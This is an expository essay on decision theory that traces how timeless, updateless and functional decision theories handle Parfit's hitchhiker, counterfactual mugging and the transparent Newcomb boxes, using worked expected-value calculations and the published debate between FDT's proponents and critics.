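If Omega predicts perfectly, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500 before the toss, and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that the coin has come up heads, paying only loses her $1,000. If Omega had asked for her answer before looking at the coin, she would have agreed to pay under every theory in this debate.

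Yudkowsky thought the only reflectively consistent answer was to pay even after hearing "heads", because an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to accept them. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but he had no general, formal theory for doing so.

A traveller in the city seems to be in the same fix, since she too knows how things turned out. The difference lies in what the known fact depends on. For the coin, the timeless agent's network looks like this:

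| Part of the network | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The coin | Chance |
| Her computation's output, given "heads" | Her way of deciding |
| Omega's prediction | The output |
| Her final wealth | The coin, the prediction and her act |

When she sets her output to "refuse", she recomputes Omega's prediction, which changes from "she would pay" to "she would refuse". That prediction affects her wealth only if the coin landed tails. The coin stays heads because it does not depend on her output, so refusing saves her $1,000. In the city, it mattered whether she set her output before or after taking account of what she had seen. Here the coin is certain to be heads in either order, so she refuses both ways.

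In Parfit's hitchhiker, the rescue depended on the output of the agent's decision procedure, so when she recomputes expected utility in the city, the calculation again includes being left in the desert. In counterfactual mugging, the coin flip doesn't depend on her output, so once she has seen heads, recomputing can't bring tails back into the calculation.

| Situation | Does her output affect what happens in the possibilities she has ruled out? | Does her output affect the fact she observed? | Timeless agent | Updateless agent |
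|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, after a red ball | No | No | Answers 4/9 | Answers 4/9 |
| Hitchhiker, in the city | Yes | Yes | Pays, on Yudkowsky's calculation | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Yes | No | Refuses | Pays |

Dai's program for the coin uses smaller sums. The agent starts with $100, Omega asks for $100 on heads, and the prize on tails is $10,000. The heads and tails runs each have weight one half. If S answers "give $100" on the input "heads", it ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both runs. Omega never asks S for money in the tails run, but its prediction there depends on what S would do on heads, so S has to count that run. The hitchhiker calculation includes the desert runs for the same reason.

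This works even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, as long as choosing "give $100" makes Omega sufficiently more likely to predict that choice. With Dai's figures, giving pays off if it raises the chance of that prediction by more than one percentage point.

Yudkowsky noted in the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory* that Omega could use an unknown binary digit of pi instead of the coin. An agent who pays must then keep giving weight to a world where that digit is different, although no such world is mathematically possible. Another commenter doubted that not updating was the central insight, partly because the rule assumed an agent who already knew all the logical facts, and so did not cover such digits. UDT leaves this problem to its mathematical intuition, which is unexplained.

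The line between the two problems also blurs when an observation that does depend on the agent's output surprises the agent. Suppose a merchant's partner is a good judge of character. She expects him not to cheat her if she is someone who would punish him, though punishing him would hurt her too. He cheats her. If she was sure that she would punish him, she may conclude that he misjudged her. His mistake does not depend on her output, so punishing him gains her nothing, and a timeless merchant may let it go. An updateless merchant uses the beliefs she held before he cheated, when a policy of punishing was worth having, so she punishes him. The traveller who is surprised to find herself in the city is in a similar position.

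### Attempts to make the timeless agent pay

The thread *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010) began with a reader who could not find out whether it did. One commenter argued that it ought to. By Dai's calculation, paying is worth $4,950 to the agent before the toss and −$100 after it, while refusing is worth $0 at both times, and the commenter thought it would be odd if the passing of time stopped a timeless agent from winning. But TDT is timeless only about the results of computations. It lets an agent treat a past prediction, but not a past coin toss, as depending on her present choice.

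Another reply in the thread called TDT "underspecified" and reported Nesov's view that one could set it up by hand to pay, which others doubted. A commenter under a different post, *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition*, said that a suitable dependency graph can make a timeless agent agree with any updateless decision. Asked for a graph that would make the agent pay Omega, the commenter conceded that it would have to represent what the agent cares about, including the counterfactual world, rather than what is real. A graph that keeps the tails world at half weight after the agent has heard "heads" plays the same role as Dai's list of programs, so this repair amounts to adopting UDT.

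An agent who updates can still have a reason to pay, depending on how Omega makes predictions. If Omega simulates the agent hearing "heads", and the simulated agent can't tell that she is a simulation, then hearing "heads" does not settle how the real coin fell. A commenter under Yudkowsky's July post worked out that the agent should pay if she puts the chance that she is the simulation above 1 in 1,001, as long as she cares about the real agent's money. This argument gives no reason to pay to an agent whose Omega only studied her brain, or to a traveller whose driver only looked at her face.

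Some readers of that post thought the agent should keep her money. One proposed that she pay only if she did not know the coin had come up heads, but then saw that this solved little, since Omega could base its offer on what she would do after being told "heads".

Another commenter raised an objection that is harder to dismiss, involving a second being, Z, who takes $1,000,000 from anyone who would pay Omega. A policy of paying has an expected gain of $499,500 if Omega turns up and loses $1,000,000 if Z does, so it makes sense only if Omega is about twice as likely to appear as Z. Someone replied that the agent has evidence for Omega and none for Z. But an updateless agent cannot use Omega's arrival as a reason to ignore Z, because she has to weigh them by the beliefs she held before either appeared. The commenter concluded that her choice must depend on her prior beliefs as well as her current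 ones.

This also applies to the hitchhiker, in a mild form. Once in the city, an updateless traveller should, strictly, still allow for drivers who rescue only people who would cheat an ordinary driver. She still pays, because drivers who want to be paid are surely much more common. But her decision depends partly on that guess about drivers she has never met, whereas a timeless traveller can start from the driver she actually met.

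### Who needed the change, and why

Nesov told readers of *Towards a New Decision Theory* that he had for months been talking about deciding without updating, and that he had devised counterfactual mugging to show where the idea applied. He saw it as the ordinary rule of maximising expected value, applied to a whole strategy instead of a single decision, and did not think it was new. Dai credited him with both the problem and its solution, and claimed only to have made the solution easier to understand.

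Yudkowsky's July post originally credited the coin problem to Drescher. He then corrected this, saying that Drescher's book had a related problem. That problem is the stricter form of the transparent boxes, in which the agent must be willing to take box B alone even if it looks empty, and Omega is wrong 1% of the time.

An agent who would always leave the extra $1,000 finds box B full 99 times in 100 and averages $990,000. An agent who would leave it only on seeing a full box nearly always finds box B empty and averages $10,990. So it is better to be the first agent, but one time in a hundred she sees an empty box, leaves the $1,000 anyway and gets nothing. Since she would leave the money whether the box was full or empty, an empty box means that Omega predicted wrongly, and her choice has no effect on whether Omega makes that mistake.

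Drescher recalled in the comments that his book had defended leaving the money even when the box is empty. He saw the same structure in Nesov's coin. In both cases, the agent gives up a small sum for the sake of a large reward that she would have received if a chance event had gone the other way, and she knows that it did not. He also argued for keeping the original probabilities when deciding. The transparent boxes therefore played a part in the move to updatelessness, through the agent who finds the box empty. The hitchhiker case has no such agent, because the driver does not ask for $1,000 from a traveller he is about to leave in the desert.

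Yudkowsky at first missed that Dai's post dropped updating. He said counterfactual mugging was not among the problems TDT covered, because by the time the agent answers, her probability for heads is no longer one half. Dai pointed out that his agent keeps using the original probabilities whatever it sees. Yudkowsky then wrote that there might be an argument that "forces" Dai's theory, since an agent who expects counterfactual muggings would want to behave this way, and that Dai had found a simple algorithm that did so. He congratulated Dai on possibly solving one of the problems from the July list.

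Yudkowsky was uneasy about one consequence of updatelessness. Suppose a coin is tossed. On tails, the agent wakes in a red room. On heads, one copy of her wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake in green rooms. If she wakes in a red room, ordinary updating makes her almost certain of tails, since on heads nearly all her copies would see green. But exactly one agent is in a red room either way, so her decision there counts once in each world, and an updateless agent acts as if the chance of tails were 50%. Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards".

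Dai had come to the theory through puzzles of this sort. He had been thinking since 1997 about how people should use probabilities if minds could be copied. In 2001 he described a similar way of deciding on a mailing list, and he recalled thinking it so alien that probably nobody could practise it. He told Yudkowsky that the idea "fell out of" the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. If they all exist, a decision cannot create one, so the only consequences Dai could see for a decision were logical ones. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that his original reason for thinking in an updateless direction was anthropic reasoning, which concerns what an observer can infer from her own existence and situation.

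Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) was meant to collect every problem that had helped motivate the first version of the theory. It includes Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the question of how to bet on unproved mathematics, and Sleeping Beauty, in which a coin toss decides whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, with no memory of earlier wakings. Parfit's hitchhiker is not on it. The omission would mean little on its own, since Newcomb's problem is a close relative and Dai was writing three years later. But it fits what people said in 2009, when Yudkowsky had already listed the hitchhiker among the cases that TDT solved.

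The argument for moving from timeless to updateless decision theory (UDT) came from counterfactual mugging rather than from Parfit's hitchhiker. In the comments under Dai's 2009 post, Yudkowsky used the hitchhiker to argue for an earlier step, from causal to timeless reasoning. By late 2010, a commenter on *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* described it as the consensus that counterfactual mugging was a pretty good argument for UDT if one had to choose between the two theories. The same commenter wished that someone would formally define the class of problems on which the two theories agree.

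## 2017: functional decision theory and the driver's prediction

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, pays the driver. She sets the output of her own decision computation, as a timeless agent does. As the theory's main equation is written, she also keeps the beliefs she held before her latest observation, as an updateless agent does. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) called FDT a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's earlier one.

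An FDT agent treats her way of deciding as a fixed mathematical function that takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The function has one answer for each input, just as 6288 + 1048 has one sum. She asks which answer would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everything in the world that would be different if the answer were different.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of connection subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, as the calculators on Mars and Venus do, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on the display, and therefore on the sum, although she does no arithmetic herself. Coincidence does not create subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen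 to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink even if the scribe had bought a green one.

### The equation

A causal decision theorist who has observed x picks the act a with the highest value of

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

A functional decision theorist picks the act a with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The second formula is equation 4 in the 2017 paper. V is the value of the outcome, and E is its expected value. P is the agent's beliefs, G is her graph of what depends on what, and "do" is Pearl's intervention. A causal theorist's graph has only causal arrows, while an FDT agent's graph also has arrows for logical and mathematical dependence.

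FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets is a variable in the agent's model, standing for what her function returns given P, G and x. She can include this variable before she knows its value, just as the engineer with the two calculators can include a node for a product she has not worked out. She can then consult the variable to work out its value, although this looks circular. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, which shows how to build a structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

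An FDT agent, like a timeless one, intervenes on the output that produces her act, whereas a CDT agent intervenes on the act itself. The FDT agent therefore recomputes the driver's judgement and whether she gets the ride. Soares and Levinstein summarize this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

The two theories also differ in how the agent uses what she observes. The causal theorist conditions on it, because "OBS = x" stands to the right of the bar, so she discards every possibility in which she would have seen something else. In equation 4, x appears only in the name of the variable she sets. An FDT agent who sees the city sets FDT(P, G, "in the city"), and if she were still in the desert, she would set FDT(P, G, "in the desert"). Her beliefs P are the same in both places. She uses what she sees to identify which of the function's outputs she is now choosing, much as Dai's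 program S uses the input X to identify which of its calls it is answering.

Yudkowsky's formula for the timeless agent had her take the "rest of universe" as given, and it was unclear whether that included the rescue. Equation 4 has no such term. So the traveller who had given herself only a 0.1% chance of paying does not conclude from her rescue that the driver made a mistake, and she pays.

### From the city back to the desert

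Yudkowsky and Soares describe the driver as extraordinarily good at detecting lies. A few paragraphs later, when they compare Parfit's hitchhiker with the transparent boxes, they describe him as predicting whether the traveller will pay. To apply equation 4, one has to explain how the driver's judgment about whether she is lying depends on what her function returns in a city she has not yet reached.

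In the desert, the driver asks the traveller whether she will pay. To know the answer, she has to work out what she will do on arrival. If she reasons accurately, she is working out what her function returns on the input "in the city", which is the same problem she will solve again when she gets there. She is in the position of the two calculators, except that one calculation takes place in the desert and the other in the city a few hours later. The rest is ordinary cause and effect:

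| Link | If the function returns "pay" | If the function returns "refuse" | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she expects of herself | She will pay | She will refuse | She works out the same function in advance |
| Her "yes" to the driver | Sincere | A lie | It is sincere only if she expects to pay |
| Her face | An honest expression | Signs of lying | Her beliefs affect her expression |
| The driver's judgement | 99% "she will pay" | 99% "she will refuse" | He reads her face |
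| The ride | 99% | 1% | He takes only those he expects to pay |
| Her act, if she reaches the city | Pays | Refuses | Her brain works out the function there |

No signal travels from the city to the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their FDT agent can understand modern physics and still reason this way. She just thinks it foolish to imagine her act changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same.

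Parfit's narrator could not sincerely promise to pay, because he knew he would not. An FDT agent also cannot choose to expect one act of herself and then perform another. But the narrator treats it as a settled fact that he never accepts a pure loss, and it follows that he will not pay. The FDT agent has not yet settled what her function returns in the city, and for each possible answer she also considers what she would have expected of herself in the desert.

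The traveller may not know herself this well. Suppose that she correctly foresees her own act in the city 90% of the time and that the driver tells sincere answers from lies 99% of the time. If she will in fact pay, he takes her when she foresees this and he reads her correctly, or when she wrongly expects to refuse and he misses the lie. The probability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2%. If she will in fact refuse, the same reasoning gives 10.8%. Paying is then worth $891,108 and refusing $108,000. The better she knows herself, the better a lie detector predicts her act, but with this driver, paying is worth more even if she foresees her act only slightly more than half the time.

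### How accurate the driver must be

With the standard numbers and death valued at zero, equation 4 gives the traveller in the city 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 for paying and 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 for refusing, so she pays. These are the same values that the two policies had in the desert.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, analyzed the case with a driver who is right only 70% of the time, and counted death as a loss of $1,000,000 instead of as zero. The expected value was −$300,700 for paying and −$700,000 for refusing. Adding $1,000,000 to both gives $699,300 and $300,000 on the scale used here, so paying is still better even with this much less accurate driver.

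To find the lowest accuracy at which paying wins, let V be the value of rescue, c the price of the ride, and p the chance that the driver judges correctly. Paying is worth p(V − c), and refusing is worth (1 − p)V. Paying is better when

p(V − c) > (1 − p)V

which rearranges to

p > V / (2V − c)

With V at $1,000,000 and c at $1,000, the threshold is about 50.03%. A higher price raises the threshold, so if the driver asked for $500,000, he would have to be right more than two thirds of the time. If the driver were right 99% of the time, the traveller would pay any price up to about $989,899.

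This rule assumes that the driver is equally good at recognising payers and refusers. He may not be. Let s be the chance that he takes a payer and f the chance that he takes a refuser. Paying is then better when s(V − c) > fV, that is, when

f / s < 1 − c/V

With the standard amounts, an FDT agent pays only if a refuser's chance of the ride is less than 99.9% of a payer's chance. The driver can predict very badly and still meet this condition. If a suspicious driver takes only 2% of payers and 1% of refusers, paying is worth $19,980 and refusing $10,000. If a trusting driver takes 99% of payers and 98.95% of refusers, paying is worth $989,010 and refusing $989,500, so an FDT agent keeps her money.

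Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of one-sided errors in a different problem. A blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information about the agent, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but with probability 0.0009 she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. An agent who pays always receives the threat and loses $1,000. An agent who refuses loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, or $900 on average, so the FDT agent refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the FDT agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. That cannot be right, since a refuser would then lose only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%, at which a refuser would lose $1,100 on average.

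An FDT agent refuses to pay even after she receives the blackmailer's letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. If she conditioned on having received the letter and took the blackmailer's mistake as given, she would send the $1,000.

### The transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares consider Parfit's hitchhiker precisely equivalent to the transparent Newcomb problem. They work through that problem for an FDT agent they name Fiona and do not apply their equation to the hitchhiker itself.

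Fiona sees that box B is full. Her graph has one variable for what her function returns when she sees a full box and another for what it returns when she sees an empty one. The prediction determines which of them controls her act, because it determines what she sees. Let q be the probability she gives to taking both boxes if box B is empty. She sets her output for a full box and gets these values:

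| Output on seeing a full box | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | Box full, $1,000,000 | Box empty, $1,000 × q | $990,000 + $10q |
| Take both boxes | Box empty, $1,000 × q | Box full, $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990q |

She takes only box B, whatever q is. If she is sure that she would take the $1,000 with box B empty, q is 1, and the totals are $990,010 for taking only box B and $11,000 for taking both boxes. The hitchhiker's calculation has no q because a traveller left in the desert never chooses whether to pay.

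The paper's text has "$110,00 + q · $990" as the total for taking both boxes. The first figure should be $10,010, which is 1% of $1,001,000. This slip does not affect the answer, but there is another in the same passage that would. The formula that Fiona is supposed to be evaluating is

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, full) = a, OBS = full)

The expression is missing a bracket and includes the observation "OBS = full", which equation 4 leaves out. If Fiona conditioned on seeing a full box, she would take both boxes, like the causal and evidential decision theorists, and would refuse to pay in the city.

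Judging by the rest of the paper, the formula is probably the mistake. Just before it, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fiona does not respond to observations by conditioning. Their arithmetic includes a 1% chance that the box is empty, even though she can see that it is full. Their blackmail agent refuses to pay even after receiving the letter. The extra term, "OBS = full", probably came from the formulas for the causal and evidential agents earlier in the section, where it belongs. The paper has other slips of this kind. For example, it gives the value of taking one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem as $999,000, but 99% of a million is $990,000.

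Topper has a similar mismatch. Its formula for FDT conditions on x, which includes the agent's observations as well as the description of the problem. Yet its hitchhiker calculation gives a traveller who pays in town a 30% chance of having been left in the desert. Topper also says that values the agent has already observed may change in an FDT agent's hypotheticals, so the calculation evidently reflects the intended theory.

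Whether FDT counts as updateless depends on where the observation goes in its formula. If it belongs to the right of the conditioning bar, an FDT agent evaluates her options with updated beliefs, and the theory cannot explain why she pays. If it belongs only in the name of the variable she sets, she evaluates them with her original beliefs and will also pay in counterfactual mugging, as Dai's agent does. Soares and Levinstein leave observations out of their main formula. They say in a footnote that the version of FDT they favour differs from CDT in a few more important ways, and cite Dai's 2009 post for details. Later writers separated FDT's treatment of observations from the rest of the theory and studied a version that does condition on them.

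Yudkowsky and Soares also say in two footnotes that they prefer a formulation in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. They didn't use it because, as far as they could tell, it mattered only in problems with several agents. It makes no difference to the hitchhiker because she chooses after only one observation, so her output for "in the city" determines her whole policy.

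The choice of formulation does make a difference in the stricter version of the transparent boxes, in which the predictor fills box B only for an agent who would leave the $1,000 behind whether box B looked full or empty. Suppose Fiona sees a full box and assumes she would take both boxes if box B were empty. That disqualifies her from the million, so leaving the $1,000 is worth $10,990 and taking it is worth $11,000. If she sees an empty box and assumes she would take both boxes if box B were full, leaving the $1,000 is worth $10,010 and taking it is worth $11,000. Each choice is best given the other, so she takes both boxes every time and averages $11,000. If she chose the two outputs together, she would find that always leaving the $1,000 is worth $990,000. This problem has only one chooser besides the predictor, so the footnotes may have understated how often the choice of formulation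 matters.

### Whether a face-reader's judgement depends on her function

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, so the agent has a kind of twin in the predictor's mind. Soares and Levinstein say good predictors use the same decision procedures as the people they predict, or similar ones. A driver who reads faces relies instead on knowing what people look like when they lie, and he may have no idea how this traveller makes decisions.

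The scribe example answers part of this doubt. The scribe does no arithmetic, but what she writes depends on the sum because she copies the answer from a calculator. In the same way, the traveller reasons in the desert, her expression reflects the result, and the driver reads it there. Topper makes a similar point by distinguishing problems in which two agents use the same function from problems in which one agent bases a decision on another's function. Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker are of the second kind, and when the driver assesses the traveller, he sees part of how she makes her choices.

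But this answer works only if the driver reads something caused by what she expects to do, such as her expression. Suppose he goes by the shape of her jaw instead, and some gene gives people both square jaws and a habit of paying their debts. He might still be right 99% of the time. An FDT agent would treat him as a timeless agent treats the gene in the smoking case. Her chance of having got the ride is the same whether she pays or refuses, so refusing is worth more by $1,000 times that chance. She would therefore pay the driver who reads her expression but not the one who goes by her jaw, even though both are equally accurate.

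The philosopher Will MacAskill raised this problem for predictors in general in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). A predictor in Newcomb's problem might not run or represent the agent's algorithm. It might go only by nationality, for example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, although Newcomb's problem was supposed to show why an agent should take only one.

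In the online reply *FDT fails to get the answer Y&S want in most instances*, a defender of the theory accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not want to take one box in some cases of this kind, but adds that nationality might not be a clear example. Scots presumably tend to take one box for some reason, and if a Scottish agent had decided differently, that reason might have led other Scots to decide differently too. The predictor's opinion of Scots would then also have been somewhat different.

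At the hitchhiker's stakes, "somewhat" may be enough. Imagine a driver who judges travellers by their home town and gives a ride to 99% of those from this traveller's town. By the rule for unequal error rates, the traveller should pay if supposing that she refuses lowers her chance of the ride by more than about a tenth of a percentage point, from 99% to below 98.9%. That could well happen if other people from her town think as she does. If they don't, her chance stays at 99% and she should keep the money. She cannot tell from the driver's 99% record which is the case.

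Soares and Levinstein ran into the same difficulty with a problem in which a brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot a tyrant and also makes their hands shake so that they miss. A causal theorist can draw her graph from the story as it stands, but an FDT agent also needs to know how the lesion and her decision function jointly produce the act. Soares and Levinstein fill in these details in one way and conclude that she should shoot, but note that other ways would give different problems with different answers. The hitchhiker story lacks the same kind of detail if the reader knows only how often the driver is right.

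### Finding the dependences

A traveller would have trouble telling from a real driver's record whether his judgement depended on her decision function. Suppose that in one desert half the travellers would pay, and the driver takes 99% of payers and 1% of refusers. In another, 99% of travellers would pay, and the driver takes everyone. In both deserts, 99% of the driver's passengers pay him. She should pay the first driver but not the second, because the second would have taken her whatever she was going to do.

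An experiment could tell these two apart by having each driver write down his judgement of every traveller and then take her to the city whatever he wrote. The driver who takes everyone will have written "pay" each time. A second experiment could identify the driver who judges by jaws. Before some of the travellers meet him, a friend promises to refund them twice whatever they pay, which turns refusers into payers. If the driver judges by expressions, he will take more of these travellers, but if he judges by jaws, he will take no more than before.

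These are ordinary experiments about causes, and they can test the links from the traveller's expectations to the ride. They cannot test the first link, between what she expects of herself in the desert and what her function returns in the city, because nobody can make one function return two answers to the same input. The refund changes the input by giving her a reason to pay that she did not have before.

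Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. The graph G in equation 4 is therefore an input that the agent must already have. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and are unsure whether it has a satisfactory solution within Pearl's framework. Three years later, Topper also called the missing method the theory's biggest open problem.

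If the agent's decision function returns "pay" in the city, it does so necessarily, so supposing that it returns "refuse" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares considered whether the agent could avoid them by asking how she would do with a different decision function, which is at least possible. They concluded that this would not help, because the driver is judging the function she actually has, and she would still have to imagine him judging her as if that function behaved differently.

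Yudkowsky and Soares replied that mathematicians reason without much trouble about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They added that an FDT agent does not need a full theory of counterpossibles, because she only has to answer questions such as how this driver's judgement would change if her output changed. They also argued that workable methods must exist, because people have some ability to notice when someone is predicting them and to think through the effects. Finally, they argued that causal theorists face a similar difficulty in a deterministic world, where an agent can perform only one act but has to imagine performing others.

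The example of the mathematicians shows that people can reason from a false assumption, but not how they know which other facts to keep. In the driver's case, the answer seems obvious. If the hitchhiker were going to refuse to pay, she would expect to refuse, and the driver would see it in her face and drive away, while his skill at reading faces would stay the same. But the example of the home town shows how quickly the answer becomes unclear in other cases. Soares and Levinstein said that, to succeed, FDT needs a worked-out theory of these suppositions, unless someone finds another way to specify FDT. They said it also needs an account of when two different algorithms count as similar.

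Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* is mainly about the missing theory. Kocurek notes that Levinstein and Soares still acknowledge the lack in the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a defender of FDT accepts that it may be under-defined, but argues that people can build properly defined variants that do what it was meant to do.

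A traveller in a real city would have to estimate for herself how likely payers and refusers are to get a ride. She would not need exact figures, because paying is better if refusers are even 0.1% less likely than payers, in relative terms, to get one. She mainly needs to know whether there is any difference, and equation 4 does not help her determine that.

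## Since 2017: is it rational to pay once the ride is over?

Suppose the traveller knows that the driver's judgement depended on what her decision function returns in the city. She can still ask why that matters now, since the driver cannot take back the ride and refusing to pay will save her $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think a rational agent pays anyway. Philosophers who disagree mostly accept, as Parfit did, that it is good to be a person who pays, but they deny that this makes the payment itself rational.

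### The case for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares argue about the transparent boxes, but their arguments also apply to the hitchhiker because they regard the two problems as equivalent. They put little trust in the intuitions of people who would pay the driver but also take both boxes, so they look for reasons that apply to both problems. Such reasons could favour either side, since a person can become consistent either by leaving the $1,000 in the box or by refusing to pay the driver.

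Given warning, both causal and evidential decision theorists would precommit to taking only box B. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had done so. In the desert, a traveller who expects to refuse to pay the driver would pay up to $979,010, the difference in value between the two policies, for a device that forced her to pay on arrival. Precommitting takes foresight and can cost money. An FDT agent gets the same benefit without either, because she acts as she would have precommitted to act.

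Parfit's story of the drug shows where a critic will object. A device that binds the traveller to pay is valuable in the desert because it changes what the driver foresees, but in the city she would pay up to $1,000 to have it removed. Behaving as though she were bound helps her only if the driver expects it, and by the time she acts he has formed his expectation. So the argument shows that she should want the driver to expect payment, and that in the desert she should make herself a payer if she can. To show that paying is rational, it must also assume that any rational way of deciding is one the agent would choose to have.

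Yudkowsky and Soares accept that condition. They expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. Causal decision theory (CDT) fails this test because its followers would rewrite themselves if they could. They note that two causal decision theorists, Burgess and Joyce, accept this result and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather keep the word "rational" for ways of deciding that our best theory endorses. Parfit judged each act separately, however good the disposition behind it.

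The argument from the value of information relies on the common view in economics that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. An evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold that hid the contents of box B. She would also buy one in the desert, to wear until she had decided whether to pay the driver, because she will pay only if she hasn't seen the city. An FDT agent pays whether or not she has seen the city, so she doesn't need a blindfold.

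In the hitchhiker case this argument does not work against the causal decision theorist, who refuses to pay with or without the blindfold and so loses nothing by seeing the city. It has more force against the evidential decision theorist, since learning something normally cannot hurt if one can ignore it and act as one would have without it. But she can reply that this assumes nobody else reacts to what one would do with the knowledge, and the driver does. The harm came in the desert, from what the driver foresaw, and on this view she has no reason in the city to pretend she doesn't know where she is.

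Yudkowsky and Soares think both of these arguments get their force from the fact that FDT agents do better on average. They write that everyone can agree it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. It would then be strange, they argue, if the correct theory of rationality were a different one, and if parents had to hide its textbooks in case their children came to believe it.

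MacAskill replied in 2019 that what one should hope for a daughter depends on the facts and on what one knows about them. If long-dead predictors have filled boxes whose contents he doesn't know, he hopes that she follows evidential or functional decision theory, but if he knows the contents and she doesn't, he hopes that she follows causal decision theory. A parent who hears that a daughter is stranded in the desert would hope that she is someone who would pay the driver. Once the parent hears that she has reached the city, they would hope that she keeps the money, if the money is all that matters.

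A more common reply, which Gibbard and Harper gave and David Lewis repeated, is that the predictor in these problems rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that one could invent such problems. A predictor might reward only agents who always pick the alphabetically first act, which nobody would call a good way to choose. But the driver's choice depends only on whether he expects the traveller to pay, not on how she decides. Greene makes the same point with a causal decision theorist who would feel terrible guilt if he cheated his rescuer. Paying is rational by his own theory, so he gets the ride. Another causal decision theorist, who would keep the money through bad reasoning, is left behind.

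This answers the complaint that the problem is rigged, but a critic can drop it and still defend refusing. Whatever the driver has done, the traveller is $1,000 better off if she keeps her money, so refusing dominates paying. Yudkowsky and Soares treat dominance as a fallback for when no theory reliably gets the best results. They think FDT removes the need for it, but a critic will ask which results they are counting.

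### Which travellers to count

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected to judging an act by how well the kind of agent who performs it fares. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. He published his objections because the two are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory has gained little support among academic philosophers.

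In one of Schwarz's examples, a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and he will never be in such a position again. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay. An FDT agent may refuse because a known refuser would probably not have received the threat, but Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since the man has received it and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The same reasoning applies to the traveller. Being left in the desert would have been much worse than paying, but that can no longer happen to her.

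Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents do better in any sense that settles the matter. Take the 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers again:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who reach the city | 990 | 10 |
| Average for those who reach it | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average for all 1,000 | $989,010 | $10,000 |

Among people who face the choice in the city, those who refuse to pay end up $1,000 better off. Payers do better if the comparison also includes the people left in the desert. Schwarz accepts that this wider comparison makes sense for an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime. Even then, the best design depends on the agent's environment. If someone were punishing agents for following FDT, a wise engineer would build an agent that didn't follow it.

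Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to exclude such cases by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz answers that decision theorists disagree about what "depends" means. A causal decision theorist will say the problem isn't fair, because the traveller's outcome depends partly on what the driver did earlier, which the traveller can't control. An evidential decision theorist will take "depends" to be about evidence, and by that standard evidential decision theory will often win. FDT agents do best in all the fair problems only if one already accepts FDT's notion of dependence.

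Supposing that an agent performs an act raises a further difficulty. In ordinary English it is trivially true that if the traveller refused, she would refuse. But FDT's figure of $10,000 for refusing gives 99% of the weight to cases in which the driver left her in the desert, where she has nobody to refuse. Schwarz noticed the same problem with blackmail, where the argument for not giving in rests largely on cases in which no threat arrives. He advised Yudkowsky and Soares to talk only about what would happen if FDT recommended the act, not about what would happen if the agent performed it. This would make their claim clearer, but the traveller could still ask why an answer that is good in that sense should move her to pay.

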